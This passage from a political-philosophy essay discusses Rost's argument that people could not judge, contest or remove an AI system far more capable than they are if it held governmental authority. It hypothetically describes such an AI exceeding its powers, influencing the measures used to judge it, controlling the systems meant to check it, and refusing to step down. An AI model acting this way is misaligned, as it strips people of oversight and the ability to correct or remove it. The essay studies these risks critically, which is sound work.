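Voters also have to be able to judge what their rulers have done. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A central bank knows more about money than most members of parliament, but they can question its governor, see whether prices are rising and appoint somebody else. If one of these checks fails, the others still work, so members can replace the governor even if the bank explains itself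 badly.

Rost then imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with authority over a limited field such as monitoring treaties. People would need to understand its reasons, assess its performance and contest its decisions. They could do none of these if they lost the ability to judge for themselves what it is doing. A law allowing them to shut the system down would be little use if it could outwit them.

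The limits on the AI system's authority might also disappear. Legislatures could hand it one task after another because it did each one better. In an emergency it might exceed its powers and succeed, and people would be inclined to approve. Ruth's case is harsher than Rost's, which leaves most power with ordinary governments and assumes that the AI system is at least trying to do its job.

Rost takes seriously the reply that people can judge a ruler by results, just as a patient who knows no medicine can notice that her leg has healed. But Rost points out that people also need to know what would have happened otherwise, and that a very capable ruler could influence the measures they use to judge it.

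The "nothing changes" objection overlooks that other countries give people something to compare their own with. If Portugal let an AI system run its economy and Spain didn't, the Portuguese could compare wages, prices and how long people lived. The comparison would be rough, but the AI system would control only one of the two countries. Without another country to compare with, Ruth would have only her rulers' word for how much worse life would be without them.

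Rost may be too pessimistic about what people could check. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and Ruth might use other AI systems to examine what the ruling one did. Rost suggests having several systems check each other, and giving AI authority only where people can judge the results. Both ideas are sensible, but the first works only if the ruling system can't control the systems that check it.

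Suppose the AI ruler really were wiser than everyone else. Hume traced the first governments to consent because people are by nature nearly equal in strength and ability. *Political Authority and Non-Consent* replies that this equality shows very little about authority. At most it answers someone who claims to rule because he is naturally superior, so it wouldn't work against an AI system that was superior. The philosopher David Estlund gives a better answer, which Rost also uses. He argues that knowing more than other people doesn't give anyone authority over them. Ruth's doctor may know exactly what she should eat, but has no right to choose her meals.

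A wise ruler might accept limits anyway. Rost recalls Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC to deal with a military emergency. He did so in sixteen days and resigned. But he was about as strong as other men, and his city expected him to step down and could have punished him for refusing. An AI ruler might resign too, but if it refused, Ruth and her neighbours would have to remove it without help from any other country.
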